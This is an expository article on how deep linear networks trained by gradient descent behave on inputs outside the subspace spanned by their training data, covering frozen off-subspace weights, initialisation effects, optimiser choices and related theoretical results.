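# How deep linear networks trained by gradient descent behave outside the subspace of their training data

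## What training data on a subspace leave undetermined

A deep linear network is a neural network without nonlinear parts. It multiplies an input vector by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, then multiplies the result by another matrix for each further layer. The output is a linear function of the input however many layers there are, so a single matrix could compute the same function. Theorists study deep linear networks because their training resembles that of practical networks, while the equations often remain solvable. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list abrupt transitions during training and a strong dependence on the initial weights among the shared features. That dependence matters most when the training inputs all lie in a low-dimensional subspace, a flat slice through the origin of the input space, and the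 network later receives an input from outside it.

Suppose that every training input has the form (x, 0) and that the correct output is x. The linear map with coefficients (1, c) sends an input (x, y) to x + cy, so it fits the training data perfectly for any value of c. At the input (0, 1), however, the maps with c = 0, c = 1 and c = -50 return 0, 1 and -50. More examples of the form (x, 0) would not narrow the choice. The value of c in a trained network therefore comes from the initial weights and the training method.

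The general case needs some notation. Let x now stand for the whole input vector, with d entries. The data subspace is the linear subspace, of dimension s < d, that contains the noise-free training inputs, and an off-subspace direction is any input direction orthogonal to it. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the data subspace, and let P_perp = I - P. Any linear map W then splits into two parts:

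W x = W P x + W P_perp x.

Every training input satisfies P_perp x = 0, so the second term is zero on all of them and the fit depends only on WP. The off-subspace weight, W P_perp, determines how much the output changes along off-subspace directions. In the two-input example, this weight is c.

The network is trained to minimise the squared loss, which is half the squared difference between the output and the target, averaged over the N samples. If the samples span the whole data subspace, minimising this loss determines WP completely, even when the target is not linear and the best linear map leaves some error. For each output, d - s coefficients remain undetermined. With 100 input dimensions and a ten-dimensional data subspace, 90 of the 100 coefficients of a one-output map (in suitable coordinates) do not affect the loss.

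The minimum-norm solution serves as the standard of comparison among these best-fitting maps. It is the map with the smallest Euclidean norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients. By the Pythagorean theorem, that sum equals the squared norm of WP plus the squared norm of W P_perp. The data fix the first term, so the sum is smallest when W P_perp = 0. The minimum-norm solution therefore maps every direction orthogonal to the subspace to zero, and in the example it is (1, 0).

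### Many factorisations of one map

A deep linear network computes W_L...W_1 x, where W_l is the weight matrix of layer l and L is at least 2. The product W_L...W_1 is the end-to-end map. If the network has one output, this map is a vector, w. Narrow hidden layers can limit the rank of the product, but this is easy to avoid. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a two-layer network's hidden layer be at least as wide as the smaller of its input and output dimensions, so one hidden unit is enough for a single output.

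Depth thus adds parameters but no new functions. A two-layer network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 10,100 weights, but the map they produce has only 100 coefficients. This surplus is a case of overparameterisation, which more generally means having so many parameters that many settings of them fit the data equally well. Each map also has infinitely many factorisations. Wendin and Altafini (2025) point out in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that replacing W_1 by R W_1 and W_2 by W_2 R^{-1}, for any invertible matrix R, leaves the product unchanged.

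None of this would matter if training chose the end-to-end map directly. Gradient descent, however, works on the factors. It starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves each weight matrix a small step against the gradient of the loss J:

W_l ← W_l - η ∂J/∂W_l,

where η is the step size. In the limit of infinitely small steps this becomes gradient flow, the differential equation dW_l/dt = -∂J/∂W_l. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, give the usual reason for working with it: the flow is often easier to analyse, although a computer can run only the discrete version.

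By the chain rule, the gradient for one layer depends on the weights of all the others, so two networks that compute the same function can change differently when trained on the same data. The smallest example in Min and colleagues has one input, one output and two weights, u and v, with loss (1/2)(y - uv)^2 for a target y. Under gradient flow, this loss shrinks at the relative rate 2(u^2 + v^2). When y = 1 and uv = 0.5, the rate is 2 if the two weights are equal and about 50 if u = 5 and v = 0.1. The second network's loss therefore shrinks about 25 times as fast, although both networks compute the same function.

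*On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) derives how the end-to-end map changes during training at any depth. The map moves as it would under direct gradient descent, except that the other layers first rescale the gradient, which favours directions in which the map has already moved. The paper also proves that no penalty term added to the one-layer loss can reproduce this effect. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) extends the point to classification, where depth can change how accuracy develops during training even though the network can still compute only linear functions.

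Factorisation can also change where training ends. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others, without an explicit penalty. If the only training sample is the input (1, 2) with target 2, every w with w_1 + 2w_2 = 2 fits it. A one-layer model that starts at zero reaches the minimum-norm solution, (0.4, 0.8). Chou and colleagues study networks of two or more layers in which each weight matrix is diagonal and every diagonal entry starts at the same small positive number. In these networks, gradient flow ends close to the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of entries, which here is (0, 1). If the entries start at 0.001, the paper's bound places the sum within about 5 per cent of its minimum for two layers and within about 0.04 per cent for three. The two solutions differ by (-0.4, 0.2), which is orthogonal to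 the sample, so they differ only in their off-subspace weight.

Results on networks with full, rather than diagonal, matrices often begin from balanced weights. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) calls weights balanced if

W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1} = W_l W_l^T

at every pair of adjacent layers. Gradient flow preserves this property, and the argument, which Arora and colleagues sketch, is short. The chain rule gives W_{l+1}^T (dW_{l+1}/dt) = (dW_l/dt) W_l^T at every moment. Add to each side its own transpose, and the left side becomes the time derivative of W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1}, the right side that of W_l W_l^T. The difference between the two products therefore never changes, and if it starts at zero it stays there.

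Balance removes most of the freedom in the factors. The map (1, c) can be written as a number a times a vector (u, v), which is a two-layer network with one hidden unit. Any non-zero a is possible without balance, but balance requires a^2 = u^2 + v^2, which leaves only a = ±(1 + c^2)^{1/4}. With balanced weights, the end-to-end map therefore follows a differential equation that does not involve the separate layers. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) shows for the one-output case that rotating the inputs only rotates the path that the map follows, so one can choose coordinates in which the first s axes span the data subspace. The result also means that these networks cannot have the bias toward solutions with many zero entries that diagonal networks have, because rotation does not preserve zeros. Balance holds approximately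 when the initial weights are close to zero, but larger random weights generally violate it.

### Confined inputs and scarce samples

Much of the theory of deep linear networks avoids this problem by assuming that the training inputs span the whole input space. The best linear map is then unique, so training runs can differ only in the factors they find and the time they take. Wendin and Altafini make this assumption, and He and colleagues note it in the earlier convergence results that they review. Min and colleagues study the opposite case, where the input dimension d is larger than the rank of the data matrix.

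In one case, the inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace. He and colleagues study this setting as the linear version of the common hypothesis that natural data, such as images, lie near a low-dimensional surface in a much larger space. Once the samples span the subspace, further samples give no information about the other directions. With d = 100 and s = 10, ten thousand samples leave the same 90 directions uncovered as ten linearly independent samples. (Noise that pushes the inputs off the subspace changes this, because the loss then depends on every coefficient.) A test input from the same source also lies in the subspace, so the off-subspace weight does not affect the prediction. It matters if later inputs leave the subspace, for example because a sensor starts to pick up something that was absent during training.

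In the other situation, the inputs vary in all d directions, but there are too few of them to span the space (N < d). *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (Chatterji and Long, 2022) studies this case. The data subspace, onto which P projects, is now the span of the samples. Its dimension is normally N, and it grows with each new sample until it fills the whole space. A different draw of samples would give a different subspace. A new test input almost always has a component outside the subspace, even though it comes from the same distribution as the training inputs. If d = 100, N = 60 and the inputs have no preferred direction, on average 40 per cent of a test input's squared length lies outside the span. The off-subspace weight therefore affects the ordinary test error, even without a shift in the input distribution.

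In both cases, the loss determines WP but does not depend on W P_perp, and Chatterji and Long split the learned map in the same way. The cases differ in how often W P_perp affects the output for a test input, and in whether there is reason to think W P_perp should be zero.

### Error away from the data subspace

He and colleagues measure the harm by splitting the error at a test input x. Let f be the trained network and g the true target on the data subspace, and suppose that the correct answer at x is g(Px), the target's value at the nearest point of the subspace. Then

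|f(x) - g(Px)| ≤ |f(Px) - g(Px)| + |f(x) - f(Px)|.

The first term on the right is the error on the subspace, where the network had training data. The second is the amount by which the output varies as the input moves away from the subspace, which they call the stability error. For a linear network with one output it is the absolute value of w^T P_perp x, and this is at most

‖P_perp w‖ · ‖P_perp x‖,

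the size of the off-subspace weight times the distance of the input from the data subspace. Their analysis concentrates on this second term and assumes that other means can control the first.

With c = 3 in the two-input example, the test input (1, 0.1) produces the output 1.3 instead of 1. The error on the subspace is zero and the stability error is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the total error equals the bound. In higher dimensions, the bound describes the worst case, in which the input moves along the direction where w is largest. An adversary who knew w could choose that direction, but a random displacement usually causes a smaller error. If 90 off-subspace directions are equally likely, the root-mean-square error is the bound divided by the square root of 90, or about a tenth of it.

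The split assumes that the true target depends only on position within the data subspace and so stays constant in off-subspace directions. He and colleagues call this assumption crucial, and add that neither the model nor the training algorithm uses it. It matters only for judging the result. If it holds, the correct off-subspace weight is zero, the minimum-norm solution extends the target correctly, and any remaining off-subspace weight is a defect.

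A small off-subspace weight is not necessarily right. Suppose the true rule in the two-input example is x + 2y. Since y was always zero in training, the training data are unchanged, and the map (1, 0) still fits them perfectly. At (0, 1) it returns 0, but the correct answer is 2. A network whose learned weight on y, c, ended at 2 would be correct everywhere. The error at (x, y) is the gap between c and the true coefficient, times y. The training data do not determine that coefficient, so a preference for small c has to come from knowledge of the problem, which is sometimes available. If a coordinate was zero in training because it carries only interference, it is sensible to guess that the output does not depend on it, but there is little reason to guess this if the coordinate was zero because some relevant condition never arose.

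When samples are scarce, the assumption is hard to defend, because their span depends on which ones happened to be drawn, and there is no reason to expect the true map to vanish outside it. The minimum-norm solution then misses whatever part of the true map lies off the span. Chatterji and Long therefore judge a learned map by its prediction error over the whole input distribution. They observe that a non-zero random start usually increases that error, since random weights are a poor guess at the true map, though in rare cases a lucky guess may reduce it.

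## Linear regression: the weights that gradient descent never changes

With a single layer there is nothing to factorise. The end-to-end map is the weight vector w itself, and training is ordinary linear regression. For inputs x_i with targets y_i, the loss and its gradient are

J(w) = (1/2N) Σ_i (w^T x_i - y_i)^2,

∇J(w) = (1/N) Σ_i r_i x_i, with r_i = w^T x_i - y_i.

The gradient is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by its residual r_i, the amount by which the current output misses the target. Every input lies in the data subspace, so the sum does too, and P_perp ∇J(w) = 0. A gradient step therefore cannot alter the off-subspace weight, and after any number of steps

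P_perp w(t) = P_perp w(0).

The argument holds for any targets and step size, whether or not training converges. He and colleagues use it as an introductory example for inputs confined to a fixed subspace. In *Direction Matters*, Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020) present it for the case where samples are scarce.

In the two-input example, the training inputs are (x, 0) and the targets are x. If x^2 averages 1 over the samples, each step changes the first weight by -η(w_1 - 1) and leaves the second unchanged. With η = 0.5 and initial weights (0, 3), the first weight goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, converging to 1, while the second stays at 3. The trained map is therefore (1, 3). Initial weights of (0, -50) would have produced (1, -50). The undetermined coefficient c is the initial value of the second weight.

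### The best fit closest to the start

Wu and colleagues identify the end point with a short calculation. For any best-fitting w,

‖w - w(0)‖^2 = ‖Pw - Pw(0)‖^2 + ‖P_perp w - P_perp w(0)‖^2.

All best-fitting maps have the same Pw, so the first term is the same for all of them. The second term is zero only if w keeps its initial off-subspace weight, as it does under gradient descent. So if gradient descent converges to a best fit, it converges to the one closest to its starting point. In the example, (1, 3) is at distance 1 from the start (0, 3), whereas (1, 0) is at distance 3.16. If the start is zero, the closest best fit is the minimum-norm solution. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) credits this result to Engl and colleagues (1996).

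Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, give the whole path for a constant step size. Write w_min for the minimum-norm solution and M for the matrix (1/N) Σ_i x_i x_i^T. After t steps, their formula amounts to

w(t) = w_min + P_perp w(0) + (I - ηM)^t (P w(0) - w_min).

Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ > 0, the last term is multiplied by 1 - ηλ at each step. It vanishes in the limit if η is between 0 and 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of M. The middle term, P_perp w(0), never changes. Stark and Steinberger's conclusion that it does not influence predictions holds only if test inputs stay in the data subspace. For test inputs with covariance matrix Σ, and initial weights unrelated to the true ones, it adds w(0)^T P_perp Σ P_perp w(0) to the mean squared error. If Σ is the identity, this equals the squared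 length of P_perp w(0).

Every individual weight can change even though part of the weight vector stays constant. In the one-sample problem from the previous section, with input (1, 2) and target 2, gradient descent starting at (1, 0) ends at (1.2, 0.4), so both weights change. The starting vector is the sum of (0.2, 0.4), which is parallel to the input, and (0.8, -0.4), which is orthogonal to it. Gradient descent changes only the parallel component, which becomes (0.4, 0.8).

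### Which optimisers keep the property

Training usually computes each gradient from a minibatch, a small random subset of the samples. This gradient is still a sum of training inputs, so the off-subspace weight stays fixed. Batch size can change only the path the weights take within the data subspace, which matters if training stops early. Wu and colleagues show that, with a moderate step size that is later reduced, minibatch training approaches the solution along the directions in which the inputs vary most, while full-batch training approaches it along those in which they vary least.

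Momentum replaces the gradient step with a velocity v, which is updated by v ← βv - η∇J(w) and then added to w. If v starts at zero, it is always a combination of past gradients, so it lies in the data subspace. If v starts with an off-subspace part u, the off-subspace weight shifts by a total of uβ/(1 - β), which is 9u for β = 0.9.

Methods that rescale each coordinate of the gradient separately can change the off-subspace weights. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, divides a running average of each coordinate's gradient by its running root mean square. On the sample (1, 2), every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2). The division cancels the factor of two between the coordinates, so both weights move by equal amounts (apart from the effect of a small constant in Adam's denominator). From a zero start, Adam therefore moves along (1, 1), and the only map on that line that fits the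 sample is (2/3, 2/3). The off-subspace part of this map is about (0.27, -0.13), although the initial weights had no such part. In the (1, c) example, Adam would leave the off-subspace weight unchanged, because the second coordinate of the gradient is always zero and rescaling keeps it at zero. The off-subspace weights change when the data subspace is tilted relative to the coordinate axes.

*To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) points out that projecting any fitting solution onto the span of the data recovers the minimum-norm solution. For example, projecting (2/3, 2/3) onto the line through the origin and (1, 2) gives (0.4, 0.8).

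It is less clear whether one should undo it. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (Shah, Basu and colleagues, 2020) studies updates that multiply the gradient by a changing matrix. It proves that, with suitable step sizes, the on-subspace part of the weights reaches the same fit as under gradient descent, while the off-subspace part can settle somewhere else. With 50 dimensions and 10 samples, the test error was 81.56 for gradient descent and 76.94 for a diagonal version of AdaGrad, another coordinate-wise method. With 40 samples, gradient descent did better, with an error of 18.62 against AdaGrad's 19.56. Projecting AdaGrad's rescaling onto the data span gave errors close to those of gradient descent (81.65 and 18.65). These are averages of only five runs, but they fit the earlier point that a zero off-subspace weight can be wrong.

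With Adam, even the batch size can change which solution training converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that full-batch Adam and Adam on one sample at a time converge to different linear classifiers on a specially structured family of data sets.

### Initial weights and test error

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out what the unchanged weights cost when samples are scarce. In their setting a "teacher", a linear map with random weights, produces the targets and a "student" learns from them. The inputs have d independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d. Let each teacher weight have variance 1 and each initial student weight variance q. The targets also contain random noise of variance 1/SNR, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. (This noise affects only the targets, not the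 inputs.)

Advani and Saxe rotate the coordinates to the eigenvectors of the input correlation matrix. Each rotated weight then changes independently of the others, at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. When N < d, a fraction 1 - N/d of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the corresponding weights keep their initial values. Advani and Saxe call these directions the "frozen subspace". In the published version, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) add that all the weights typically change in the original coordinates.

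Along a frozen direction, the student's weight is a random number of variance q and the teacher's an independent one of variance 1, so the mean squared gap between them is 1 + q. Letting the training time go to infinity in Advani and Saxe's formula gives, for large d and N < d, the test error

E = (1 - N/d)(1 + q) + (1/SNR) · d/(d - N).

The second term combines the noise in the test target with the harm done by fitting noise in the training targets. When N > d there are no frozen directions, and the error is (1/SNR) · N/(N - d) whatever the initial weights were. For SNR = 5, the two formulas give these values:

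| N/d | Zero start (q = 0) | Same variance as teacher (q = 1) | Four times the variance (q = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 2.02 | 4.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 2.90 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A student that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.2. With half as many samples as dimensions, a student that starts at the teacher's scale ends up with a higher error than this, despite fitting every training sample. A student that starts at zero still has an error of 0.5 from the teacher's weight outside the training subspace. The errors at N/d = 0.9 are high instead because some eigenvalues are positive but tiny, and fitting the noise along those directions requires very large weights.

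Advani and Saxe found excellent agreement between their theory and simulations at d = 300, using 150, 300 and 600 samples and 20 trials. The simulations started from zero weights, so they did not test the dependence on q. That dependence rests on the derivation, which is simple enough to leave little doubt.

Stopping early limits how much the model fits noise, but it does not affect the weights in the frozen directions. The paper estimates the error at the best stopping time by using the error under the best-tuned penalty on squared weights. Early stopping nearly matches that error when the initial weights are small. At N/d = 0.5 and SNR = 5, the estimate is 0.82 for q = 0 and 1.35 for q = 1, not far below the errors after unlimited training.

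### Removing the frozen weights

In linear regression the remedy is to start at zero. A deep linear network cannot do so, because with all its weights at zero every gradient vanishes, and starting from very small weights makes training slow. Bansal, Advani and colleagues (2018), in *Minnorm training*, instead proposed an algorithm that removes the frozen weights during training. It looks for the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares over all layers, that fit every training sample exactly. To enforce the fit, it gives each sample a multiplier μ_i and works with the function

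(1/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖^2 + Σ_i μ_i (y_i - ŷ_i) + (κ/2) Σ_i (ŷ_i - y_i)^2,

where ŷ_i is the network's output and the last term damps oscillations. The algorithm alternates between two updates. It takes a gradient step on the weights, and then increases each μ_i in proportion to the remaining error y_i - ŷ_i, so that samples the network keeps missing gain influence.

Only the first term has a gradient in the frozen directions. In linear regression, each step multiplies the off-subspace weight by 1 - η. With η = 0.01, the initial value c = 3 in the two-input example would fall to about 0.02 after 500 steps. Meanwhile, the multipliers keep changing until the fit is exact. Ordinary weight decay also shrinks the off-subspace weight, but it leaves some training error because it also shrinks the weights that fit the data.

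Bansal and colleagues compared Minnorm training with full-batch gradient descent on three-layer linear networks with 300 hidden units, using Advani and Saxe's student-teacher task with 150 samples and SNR = 5. In such networks, gradient descent leaves the first layer's off-subspace weights frozen, though the later layers can still change how those weights affect the output. The initial weight scale was 1, which the paper describes as the best practice of the time for fast training. Minnorm training reached a lower final test error than gradient descent and showed no late rise in error. It eventually matched a network from which the researchers had removed the frozen weights by hand. When they varied the initial scale, averaging over 20 runs, the final error depended on the scale for gradient descent but not for Minnorm training.

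The theory predicts the match with pruning. Both methods fit all the samples and leave no weight outside the training data's subspace, so both must end at the minimum-norm solution. If the networks had 300 inputs as well as 300 hidden units, Advani and Saxe's formula gives that solution an error of 0.9.

The method also reduced test error in a nonlinear network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 1.46 per cent, compared with 1.82 per cent for ordinary minibatch training and 1.74 per cent with weight decay. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the frozen weights, so the gain may have come from smaller weights elsewhere. Bansal and colleagues recommend the method only when the labels are accurate, because it also fits wrong labels exactly.

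## Two-layer linear networks: fixed input weights, changing output

In linear regression, the off-subspace weight keeps its initial value, so the response to an off-subspace input doesn't change during training. In a two-layer network, this response does change, because it depends on both the off-subspace input weights, which stay fixed, and the second-layer weights, which training changes.

Take a network of any depth L and collect its residuals r_i = W_L...W_1 x_i - y_i in the matrix

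G = (1/N) Σ_i r_i x_i^T.

By the chain rule, the gradient for the first layer is

∂J/∂W_1 = (W_L...W_2)^T G.

Every row of G is a combination of training inputs, so G P_perp = 0. The matrix W_1 P_perp, called the frozen block, therefore receives no gradient and keeps its initial value. The layers above it do change. At time t, the off-subspace weight is

W_L(t)...W_2(t) W_1(0) P_perp.

Without noise or weight decay, this identity holds for any step size and for minibatches. With L = 1 there are no layers above the first, so the identity reduces to the regression result. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* points out the same freezing in the first layer of ReLU networks, a common nonlinear type, where the gradient for each hidden unit is still a sum of training inputs.

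The identity also limits how training can change the off-subspace weight. If the network has one hidden unit and one output, the frozen block is a single vector, so training can rescale or flip the off-subspace weight but cannot otherwise change its direction. With h hidden units, the off-subspace weight is always a linear combination of h fixed vectors.

### One hidden unit

Suppose the only training input is (1, 0), with target 1. A network with one hidden unit multiplies the two inputs by u1 and u2, adds the results and multiplies the sum by v. Its end-to-end map is (u1 v, u2 v), and gradient flow gives

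du1/dt = (1 - u1 v) v,

du2/dt = 0,

dv/dt = (1 - u1 v) u1.

The loss depends only on u1 v, while the off-subspace weight is u2 v. Gradient flow conserves u1^2 + u2^2 - v^2, the difference between the two sides of the balance condition. Since u2 is fixed, u1^2 - v^2 never changes either. At the end of training u1 v = 1. For positive v, these two facts determine the final output weight:

v(∞)^2 = (c + √(c^2 + 4))/2, where c = v(0)^2 - u1(0)^2.

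Suppose the network starts from u1 = v = 0.1 and u2 = 0.5. Then c = 0 and v ends at 1, so the off-subspace weight grows tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5. The second input is zero throughout training, but the network's response to it still grows because fitting the first input increases v.

If the network instead starts from u1 = 0, v = 2 and u2 = 0.5, then c = 4 and v ends at about 2.06, so the off-subspace weight rises only from 1.00 to about 1.03. The change is small because the output weight v was already large, so a modest change in u1 was enough to fit the target. The off-subspace weight can also fall, as it does from 1 to 0.5 when the network starts from u1 = v = 2 and u2 = 0.5.

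Knowing the initial end-to-end map is not enough to predict the result. The three networks below all start by computing (0.01, 0.05).

| Initial u1 | Initial u2 | Initial v | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 10 | (1, 0.05) |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | (1, 0.5) |
| 10 | 50 | 0.001 | (1, 5) |

The first network behaves like linear regression and keeps its initial off-subspace weight. The third multiplies its whole initial map by 100, so its final off-subspace weight is 100 times that of the first, even though both started with the same function and trained on the same data.

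Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, separate this relative size of the layers, which they call the shape of the initial weights, from their overall scale. For one hidden unit with input weights u, they found a function that the trained map minimises among all maps that fit the data, provided that v^2 is at least ‖u‖^2. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, extended the result to networks whose input weights are larger. Let b = v^2 - ‖u‖^2, which gradient flow conserves, and let κ(w) = √(b^2 + 4‖w‖^2). As long as the end-to-end map never passes through zero, the trained map minimises

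(1/3)(κ(w) - 2b) √(κ(w) + b) - √(κ(w(0)) - b) · w(0)^T w/‖w(0)‖

among the maps that fit the data exactly. The first term favours a small norm and the second favours the direction of the initial map. When the input weights are much larger than the output weight, the second term dominates, as in the last row of the table.

Since κ(w) = v^2 + ‖u‖^2, the gradient of the formula's first term is √2 times u (for positive v), and the gradient of the second is √2 times u(0). At the minimum, the two must cancel along every off-subspace direction. This gives P_perp u = P_perp u(0), so the first layer again keeps its initial value in those directions.

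Starting with smaller weights overall reduces the final off-subspace weight. If all three weights in the first example start ten times smaller, v still ends at 1 but the frozen weight u2 is 0.05, so the off-subspace weight ends at 0.05 instead of 0.5. The network also takes about twice as long to reach half the target. Azulay and colleagues prove that, for any number of hidden units, the trained map approaches the minimum-norm solution as the initial weights shrink towards zero, if training fits the data.

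That result requires a fully connected first layer. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that two-layer diagonal networks in the same limit minimise a modified version of the sum of absolute coefficients. In a diagonal network, each coordinate of the first-layer gradient is multiplied by its own output weight. The off-subspace part of the first layer can therefore move when the data subspace is tilted, as it also can under Adam.

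### Starts that keep the off-subspace weight at zero

For larger networks, Min and colleagues ask which initial weights lead exactly to the minimum-norm solution. They split the first layer into a trained part A = W_1 P and the frozen block F = W_1 P_perp. In a two-layer network, gradient flow becomes

dA/dt = -W_2^T G,

dF/dt = 0,

dW_2/dt = -G A^T.

The last equation contains A rather than W_1 because G P = G. The off-subspace weight is W_2 F, and its rate of change involves a second product, A^T F:

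d(W_2 F)/dt = -G A^T F,

d(A^T F)/dt = -G^T W_2 F.

Each product drives the other. If both are zero at the start, both rates are zero and the products stay at zero. Min and colleagues therefore require

W_2(0) F = 0 and A(0)^T F = 0.

The first condition means that the initial map has no off-subspace weight. The second means that the hidden-layer values an off-subspace input produces are orthogonal to those any training input produces. Weights that satisfy both conditions continue to satisfy them under gradient flow, and the only best-fitting map such weights can produce is the minimum-norm solution. The same substitution works for gradient descent with finite steps.

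The first condition would be enough in linear regression, but it is not enough here. If the one-unit network starts from u1 = 1, u2 = 0.5 and v = 0, its initial map is zero, but u1 u2 = 0.5, so the second condition does not hold. Training then raises v to about 0.79 and the off-subspace weight to about 0.39.

With a second hidden unit, the network can meet both conditions and keep the frozen weight. Suppose the first input connects only to unit 1, the second input connects only to unit 2, and unit 2's output weight starts at zero. Unit 2 is then zero on every training input, so its output weight gets no gradient and stays at zero. The network's output therefore doesn't depend on the second input, however large the frozen weight is.

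Apart from the all-zero start, from which a deep network cannot train, starting weights that satisfy both conditions exactly often depend on the data. Min and colleagues note that constructing them requires the singular value decomposition of the data matrix, which identifies the data subspace. Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias*, use the most direct choice, a first layer whose rows are combinations of training inputs. This makes F = 0, so both conditions hold whatever the output weights are. If gradient descent then fits the data, it finds the minimum-norm solution. They cannot guarantee that gradient descent will fit the data, because the loss of a two-layer network has saddle points where the gradient vanishes before the data are fitted.

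There is also a start that works without any knowledge of the data. Varre, Vladarean and colleagues (2023), in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, set the output layer to zero and give the first layer orthogonal columns, all of length √(2γ), where γ > 0 sets the scale. (This needs at least as many hidden units as inputs.) Then W_1^T W_1 = 2γI, so

A^T F = P W_1^T W_1 P_perp = 2γ P P_perp = 0

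for every possible data subspace, and W_2 F = 0 because W_2 = 0. For data that a linear map can fit exactly, Varre and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to the minimum-norm solution at every γ. Their proof takes a different route and does not rely on the two orthogonality conditions.

Scale therefore plays a different role here than in the one-unit network. It does not affect the final map, but it does affect the hidden layer and the speed of training. With one output, the largest singular value of the first layer (the most that the layer can stretch an input of length 1) ends at

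(√(‖w‖^2 + γ^2) + γ)^{1/2},

where w is the minimum-norm solution, and the other singular values stay at √(2γ). If ‖w‖ = 1 and γ = 1, the largest is 1.55 and the others are 1.41, so the hidden layer still represents all input directions about equally. If γ = 0.0001, the values are 1.00 and 0.014, and the layer represents little except the direction of w. The small start is slower, since the paper's bound on the loss at time t is proportional to 1/(γt).

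### Wide networks with random weights

Random initial weights almost never satisfy the two conditions exactly, but they come close in wide networks because random vectors with many entries are nearly orthogonal. Min and colleagues draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance h^(-2α), where h is the number of hidden units and 1/4 < α ≤ 1/2. In coordinates aligned with the data subspace, each entry of W_2 F or A^T F is a sum of h products, each with variance h^(-4α), so its typical size is h^(1/2 - 2α). This shrinks with width only if α is greater than 1/4.

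A small initial value is not enough, because the two products can amplify each other during training. Min and colleagues bound this growth. Let Z be the matrix that stacks W_2 F on top of A^T F, let E be the part of the training error that a linear map could still remove, and let λ_max be the largest eigenvalue of Σ_i x_i x_i^T. With the loss summed rather than averaged over samples, which only changes the unit of time,

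‖Z(t)‖ ≤ ‖Z(0)‖ exp(√λ_max ∫ ‖E(τ)‖ dτ),

where the integral runs from 0 to t. The possible amplification thus depends on the total error accumulated over training. This is why the result needs fast convergence: a network that fits the data slowly gives the products more time to grow.

In the one-unit example, E is 1 - u1 v and λ_max is 1. Starting from u1 = v = 0.1, the accumulated error is 2.30, so the bound allows growth by a factor of exp(2.30) = 10, and the actual growth matches this exactly. Starting from u1 = 0 and v = 2, the accumulated error is 0.24, so the bound allows growth of 27 per cent, but ‖Z‖ grows by about 6 per cent.

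To guarantee fast convergence, Min and colleagues use the imbalance matrix

D = A A^T - W_2^T W_2.

D is the conserved difference from the balance condition without the frozen block's constant contribution, so it stays constant too. For one hidden unit, D is u1^2 - v^2. The level of imbalance is the s-th largest eigenvalue of D plus the m-th largest eigenvalue of -D, where m is the number of outputs and negative values count as zero. The error ‖E‖ shrinks at a relative rate of at least this level times λ_min, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Σ_i x_i x_i^T.

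For the one-unit network, the level is |u1^2 - v^2|. It is 4 when training starts with v = 2 and zero when training starts with u1 = v = 0.1, where this argument gives no guarantee. In a sufficiently wide random network, the level exceeds h^(1 - 2α) with high probability. Since α is at most 1/2, this lower bound does not fall as the network widens.

Near-orthogonality at the start and limited growth afterwards together give the main result. Write W_min for the minimum-norm solution and Y for the matrix of all targets. With probability at least 1 - δ, a sufficiently wide network satisfies

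‖W_2(∞)W_1(∞) - W_min‖ ≤ 2 C^(1/h^(1 - 2α)) √(m + s) · [√(m + d) + (1/2) log(2/δ)] / h^(2α - 1/2),

where C = exp(1 + (√λ_max/λ_min)‖Y‖).

The trained map agrees with W_min on the data subspace, so the left side is the size of the off-subspace weight. The norm is the largest singular value of the difference, so the bound covers every test input at once. Min and colleagues contrast this with earlier results on wide networks, which allow more general architectures but control the predictions only at a finite number of test points.

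Choosing α involves a trade-off. At α = 1/2, the bound keeps the full factor C and falls as 1/√h, so halving it takes four times as many hidden units. At α = 3/8, the initial weights are larger and training is faster, which makes the factor involving C approach 1 as h grows. But the rest of the bound falls only as h^(-1/4), so halving it takes 16 times the width. The required width, h_0^(1/(4α - 1)), also rises steeply as α approaches 1/4. Here h_0 is a polynomial in m, d, 1/δ and λ_max/λ_min^3, and moving from α = 1/2 to α = 3/8 squares the required width.

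Min and colleagues tested the case α = 1/2 with 500 input dimensions, 100 samples and one output. They trained networks with between 500 and 10,000 hidden units, five times at each width, until the loss fell below 10^(-8). The distance from the minimum-norm solution decreased with the width h in proportion to 1/√h, as the theory predicts.

The bound's rate is much more informative than its constants. For this experiment with δ = 0.05, the right-hand side exceeds 13 at 10,000 hidden units, while the minimum-norm solution has a length of about 0.45. At that width, the off-subspace weight of the random initial map is typically about √((d - s)/h) = 0.2.

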